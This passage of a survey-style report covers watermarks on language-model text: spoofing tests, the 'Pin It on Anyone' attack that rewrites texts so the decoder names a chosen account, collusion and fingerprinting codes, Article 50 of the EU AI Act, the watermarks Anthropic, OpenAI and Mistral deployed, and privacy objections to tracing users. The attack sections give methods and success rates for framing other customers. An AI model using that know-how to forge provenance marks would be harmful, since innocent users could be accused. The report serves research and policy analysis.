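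Forgers of this kind can imitate the watermark well in word sequences they have seen often, but have to guess in rare ones. The provider's own software has the green list for every sequence. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this difference, which measures whether green tokens are unusually concentrated in common sequences. Common sequences are often predictable, and even a genuine watermark is weak in predictable text, so in most settings the test compares the suspect text with a new text that the provider's model generates from the same opening.

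Gloaguen and colleagues set the test to mistake 1% of genuine texts for forgeries. With 500 tokens, it detected between 16% and 62% of forgeries, depending on the forging method and the watermark's settings. With 3,000 tokens, it detected 91–100%. A provider can reach that length by joining several texts from the same source, but a single forged post will usually be too short. The researchers expect that a forger who learns the word lists adaptively may avoid leaving these traces. The test isn't designed for piggyback spoofing, where most of the watermark is genuine. They experimented with zero-bit watermarks, but warn that spoofing a multi-bit watermark could incriminate a particular user.

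### Choosing the account without having the key

In *Pin It on Anyone*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) rewrote texts carrying multi-bit watermarks so that the decoder returned an account number of their choice. They assumed that the attacker controls one or more accounts with known payloads, knows the watermarking scheme and its settings, and can see the token probabilities of both those accounts and the unwatermarked base model. The attacker does not have the secret key or access to the decoder. They simulated the accounts on their own computers and did not attack a real service.

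The tests covered five schemes on 200-token texts from four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results for 8-bit payloads, averaged over the four models. StealthInk is a distortion-free scheme from 2025.

| Scheme | Accounts controlled | Rewritten texts that decoded to the chosen payload |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift | 1 | 100% |
| MPAC, one bit per position | 8 | 100% |
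| StealthInk | 16 | 100% |
| XMark | 16 | 100% |
| Qu's scheme | 32 | 90% |

Cyclic shift failed against an attacker with a single account because all its payloads use shifted copies of one secret string. Qu's scheme was the most resistant. The attack on it never succeeded with one account, and 16-bit payloads required 64 accounts instead of 32. XMark also resisted an attacker with one account. A large enough group of accounts defeated all five schemes.

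Batorski and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what any attacker with this access can achieve. In MPAC, the attacker doesn't know which payload position a token belongs to, and the known payloads may not be enough to tell some positions apart. If N arrangements of the desired bits are equally consistent with everything the attacker can observe, no attack can succeed with a probability above 1/N. For MPAC with one bit per position,

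N = ∏ C(s, a),

where the product runs over the groups of indistinguishable positions, s is the size of a group, and a is the number of positions in it where the desired payload differs from the attacker's own. With only one account, all eight positions of an 8-bit payload form a single group. If the desired payload differs from the attacker's in four of them, N is C(8, 4) = 70, and the attack can succeed at most 1.4% of the time. Further accounts split the groups. Once N reaches 1, the theorem offers no protection. The proof assumes that the positions within a group are truly interchangeable, and the experiments agreed with it. The decoder never returned a payload that the theorem had ruled out.

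A longer payload makes the attack harder only if the text is short. With 32 bits, the attack's success rate against MPAC levelled off at 65% for 200-token texts and 87% for 400-token texts. With 64 bits and 400 tokens, the attack on XMark succeeded 82–85% of the time, although the decoder could not read any complete payload from the original texts. The attack biased the text towards the chosen payload more strongly than the original watermark had biased it towards the genuine one. So a large number space prevents chance matches but won't stop a forger who knows the victim's account number. It does help if account numbers stay secret, because a forger who guesses will almost always pick an unused one.

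The rewritten texts were noticeably worse than ordinary paraphrases. For MPAC, two language models rated how faithfully each rewrite kept the original content on a scale from 1 to 5, and average scores were 3.1–3.6 for ordinary paraphrases and 2.3–3.2 for the attack. The lower quality matters little to someone who wants to make a harmful text trace to another customer and does not need to preserve every detail.

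Batorski and colleagues call the threat direct for open-weight models, because any user of a watermarked service can download the base model, and an insider threat for closed models. They list three ways to keep the necessary information from an attacker: hiding the account numbers, using a separate key for each account, and withholding token probabilities. In their experiments, they assumed the attacker had the probabilities of all tokens, but commercial interfaces that reveal probabilities usually show them only for the most likely tokens. They did not measure how many queries an attacker would need to estimate the missing probabilities from samples.

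### Collusion

Account holders can also confuse the decoder by mixing their outputs, without knowing how the watermark works. Suppose two customers have the payloads 1010 and 0110, which differ only in the first two positions. In a text assembled from both customers' outputs, the votes at those positions are split, so the decoder may return 1110 or 0010, and either could belong to a third customer. Something similar happens in audio, where *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that averaging two personalised copies severely damaged tracing in all five systems tested.

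Fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced in the 1990s, address this problem. A film distributor, for instance, can send each reviewer a slightly different copy, in which each scene carries one bit of that reviewer's codeword. Reviewers who combine their copies can choose whose version of a scene to leak, but only where their copies differ. The codewords are long and chosen so that any mixture from a limited number of copies can still be traced to at least one contributor.

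Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, apply these codes to text. They build a multi-bit watermark from a zero-bit one. Each payload position has two secret keys, one for the value 0 and one for 1, and the encoder watermarks the text with the key for each position's value. To read a bit, the decoder tests which of the two keys was used. The payload is the customer's codeword from a fingerprinting code that also tolerates some missing bits. The provider compares the decoded payload with the codewords of all its customers.

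One multi-bit watermarking scheme comes with a proof that, if no more than c customers collude, the provider can identify at least one of them and will not accuse an innocent customer, except with negligible probability. The provider can't expect to identify them all, because the group may publish only one member's output. The guarantee still holds when customers send many prompts and adjust them in response to earlier answers. Previous proofs covered only a single response to a single prompt.

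The proof requires a zero-bit watermark that meets three conditions. No efficient test can distinguish its output from ordinary model output without the key, it almost never appears in independently written text, and it survives edits even when customers adapt their prompts. Green-list watermarks don't meet the first condition, because they favour particular words under a fixed key. Cohen and colleagues prove that an existing watermark by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir meets all three, but its robustness depends on stretches of the original text remaining unchanged, and a thorough paraphrase would leave few of these. Cohen and colleagues also give a construction from watermarks that don't meet the first condition, but its robustness is weaker.

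Protection against collusion requires much more text. Cohen and colleagues measure length in blocks, which are passages with enough freedom of word choice to carry the zero-bit watermark. For n customers and up to c colluders, where c is greater than 1, the text must retain on the order of

c² log²(c) log(n) λ

blocks, where λ is a security parameter that controls how unlikely a failure is. Going from ten million customers to ten billion increases this expression by only 43%, but going from two colluders to four makes it 16 times as large. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give an exact length. Even without collusion, an L-bit payload needs on the order of Lλ blocks. With 30 bits, λ = 100 and a constant of 1, that would be 3,000 blocks, far more text than a typical social media post contains.

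Tracing also takes longer when customers collude, because the provider has to check every customer's codeword. The time grows with n log n, compared with log n when there is no collusion and the decoder only has to read the bits of an account number. Passages too short to trace to a customer keep the protection of the original zero-bit watermark, so the provider can still establish that its model produced them.

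## Do the text watermarks now in use identify anyone?

Several AI companies began watermarking text in 2026, mainly to comply with a European law. Anthropic and OpenAI say a test for their watermark can show that their model probably helped write a text, but not which customer requested it.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older models. According to Information Age, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the rules, which exempt very short texts.

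Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a watermark to include an account number. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study written for the European Commission and completed in January, places watermarks with longer messages outside the article's scope because they do more than show that a text is AI-generated. Puccetti still expects research on them to help improve ordinary marking.

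The study compares five approaches, including watermarks, signed metadata and provider logs, and finds that none meets all the legal requirements. Watermarks that survive editing are open to piggyback spoofing. Signed metadata can't be forged, but it is easy to remove and works only in richer file formats. A forger can defeat a combination of the two by stripping the metadata and then editing the text.

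### What the companies introduced

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The key and the last few words determine which of several plausible words the model picks. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026) states that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. Anthropic chose this design, but the method could carry such information. SynthID-Text selects words through a tournament, and the WorldCup scheme has already put a payload into a similar tournament.

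By early December, the watermark covered 19 Claude models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. It applies worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way to limit it by region. It may be unreliable on six of the older models when a customer changes sampling settings such as the temperature. The detector is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some businesses. Google uses SynthID in Gemini and has open-sourced the text version, according to InfoQ (2026). SynthID's published method tests only whether the watermark is present.

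OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on October 5 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The company is adding it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API customers anywhere can switch it on for some models. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. The detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, but does not identify the user or reveal prompts.

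That statement is narrower than Anthropic's, since it describes the detector's answer and not the contents of the watermark. However, the design that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe has no input for a message. For each token, the software:

1. uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into blocks, fill a table with random scores (one row per block) and choose a column;
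2. raises the probability of blocks that score well in that column, while keeping each block's average probability across all columns unchanged;
3. picks a block, then a token within it according to the model's own probabilities.

An "entropy budget" limits how far the key may determine the model's choice of tokens, so that the same prompt can still produce different answers. A payload would have to fit within that budget. If a step has one bit of entropy and the budget is one half, the token can carry at most half a bit.

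A provider could still trace customers with a design like this by giving each of them a separate key. Only the provider that holds the key can run the test, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out, so outsiders would struggle to find out. Customers therefore have to trust what providers say about their keys.

Mistral, a French AI company, followed on December 2 with a distortion-free watermark called Keyrings. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that the detector caught 91–95% of marked 256-token texts, with a target of 0.1% false positives. The detector returns a p-value, not a message. The software holds several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request, again so that repeated prompts get varied answers. If Mistral instead assigned the sets to customers, the choice of set would carry a small payload. With 64 sets, the most Mistral tested, the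 payload would be six bits, which is enough to sort customers into groups but not to identify an individual customer.

### What the detection rates suggest about a payload

Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target of 1% false positives, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. Detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words had changed.

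These figures give a rough estimate of how much text OpenAI would need to trace customers with an equally strong signal. If detection scores follow a normal distribution, 80% detection at 1% false positives means that marked texts score on average about 3.2 standard deviations above unmarked ones. At 400 tokens, the gap is about 4. To meet the threshold of 10⁻¹³ for tracing a text among ten million accounts, a passage must score 7.3 standard deviations above the unmarked average, which almost no 400-token passage would do. Because the gap grows with the square root of the length, passages would need roughly 1,300 to 1,700 tokens, or 1,000 to 1,300 words, for 80% of them to pass.

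The estimate assumes unedited text on a favourable subject, and a payload that uses the signal as efficiently as the zero-bit test does. It can't replace an experiment, because a detection rate doesn't show how often each payload bit would be right or how much an error-correcting code would help. The 17% figure also doesn't mean that payloads in general can't be recovered after such edits. After slightly lighter edits, WeaveMark still recovered many of its shorter payloads.

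Part of the weakness may be specific to textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compare it with Gumbel-max, an older distortion-free method in which the key fully determines each token. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing, and in which all words other than the likeliest have a combined probability of about n^(−q) at each step. As texts grow longer, detection can become reliable if

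- p + q < 1/2 for textGrain with a fixed number of columns,
- 2p + q < 1 for Gumbel-max.

When n = 10,000 and q = 0.2, the most likely word has a probability of about 84%. Ignoring constant factors, more than about 6% of the tokens must then keep the textGrain watermark, compared with 2.5% for Gumbel-max. The difference disappears when the model always has plenty of choice (q = 0). More columns can also narrow it, but not with OpenAI's detector, which adds up one score per token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose another detector that would benefit from the extra columns.

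### Identifying the provider without a payload

A zero-bit watermark can identify a provider if each provider has its own key. A text that passes the test with Anthropic's key, for example, probably came from Claude. Puccetti suggests a central verifier that first looks for signed metadata and, if it finds none, sends the text to every participating provider's detector. However, each added detector raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 providers and a 1% false-positive rate for each, an unmarked text would match at least one of them 18% of the time. At 0.1% each, that falls to 2%.

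A payload could add the model version or the date, which would help a provider find which release produced a faulty answer. Since a model has few versions, the provider could instead give each version its own key and try every key. Neither detail identifies a customer, but a timestamp accurate to the second could shorten the list of possible customers considerably if the provider keeps logs.

*CredID* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more elaborate system, in which a trusted third party coordinates the providers. When a user sends a prompt, the provider requests a seed from the third party, giving the model's name, its version and the time, but not the prompt. The third party combines this information with a secret identifier for the provider, hashes the result with a key and returns only the seed, which the provider uses in its own watermark. To trace a text, the third party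 sends it to the providers with a table of possible seeds. Each provider reports how well the text fits each seed, and the third party picks the best match.

They tested the system on 1,000 texts of 200 tokens. People wrote 250 of them, and three open models wrote 250 each, with a 20-bit payload that identified the model. Checking each text with a single provider gave the right answer 95.4% of the time on average, and combining the providers' answers raised this to 98.5%. Randomly deleting half the tokens lowered the rates to 89.7% and 95.1%.

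These rates look far better than those for account numbers, but CredID only had to tell apart three models and human writing, which is much easier than finding one customer among millions. The system also creates its own privacy problems, because the third party learns when each provider requests a seed, and several companies receive a copy of every text under investigation.

### The dispute over tracing users

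Yoo and colleagues favour a payload because it lets a provider hold users accountable without storing their queries. The provider would still need a list linking payloads to customers.

The strongest objection concerns people who publish anonymously for good reasons. An employee who asks a chatbot to polish a statement about wrongdoing at work would also publish an account number. Every copy would contain the number, which the employee couldn't see and could remove only by rewriting the text. Yoo and colleagues want the provider to decode only harmful texts, but nothing in the watermark enforces that rule. Anyone who obtains the key and the customer list, whether by court order, theft or a change of company policy, can also trace harmless texts. The blogger andreisavine argues in *AI watermarking is not the real trap* that, unless the provider had an unusually strong legal basis, putting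 personal data in every text would also conflict with the EU's data-protection law, which requires companies to collect no more than they need.

An innocent customer could lose their account or get a visit from the police because of a false match. They would struggle to dispute the match, because only the provider can repeat the test.

Providers can already trace many texts through their logs. OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers for about 30 days by default, andreisavine notes. The two methods differ in what the provider must keep and what it can find out:

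| | Payload | Log |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores | a list of account numbers | prompts and answers, linked to accounts |
| Tracing works | as long as the key and list exist | until the provider deletes the log |
| The provider learns | which account, if decoding succeeds | which account, and what the user asked for |
| Paraphrasing | often destroys the payload | makes the matching answer harder to find |
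| Main privacy risk | exposure of people who publish text | exposure of everybody's conversations |

Yoo and colleagues' privacy argument therefore works only if the provider stops keeping logs. If it keeps them for 30 days, a payload adds little during that time, and afterwards it lets people trace text that would otherwise have become anonymous. But without logs, the provider can't show that an account never received the text, which is the best evidence for clearing a customer after a false match.

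HeRo, a scheme from July 2026, offers a partial compromise through selective disclosure, which lets different verifiers read different parts of a payload. For example, a newspaper might be allowed to read the model version, while only the provider could read the account number. Fewer people can then trace a user, but this doesn't restore anonymity, because the account number is still in the text.

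### Models that anyone can download

The watermarks of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral all take effect during sampling, after the model has computed its probabilities. When the company runs the model, the customer receives only the finished text. With an open-weight model, users download the parameters and run the sampling software on their own computers, so they can leave the watermark out. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues therefore put the watermark into the parameters.

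A watermark in the parameters could identify the model but not the user, because everybody downloads the same file. To trace users, the developer would have to give each one a different copy and prevent them from sharing it. Users can also retrain an open-weight model on new data, which Puccetti calls a further challenge for marking.
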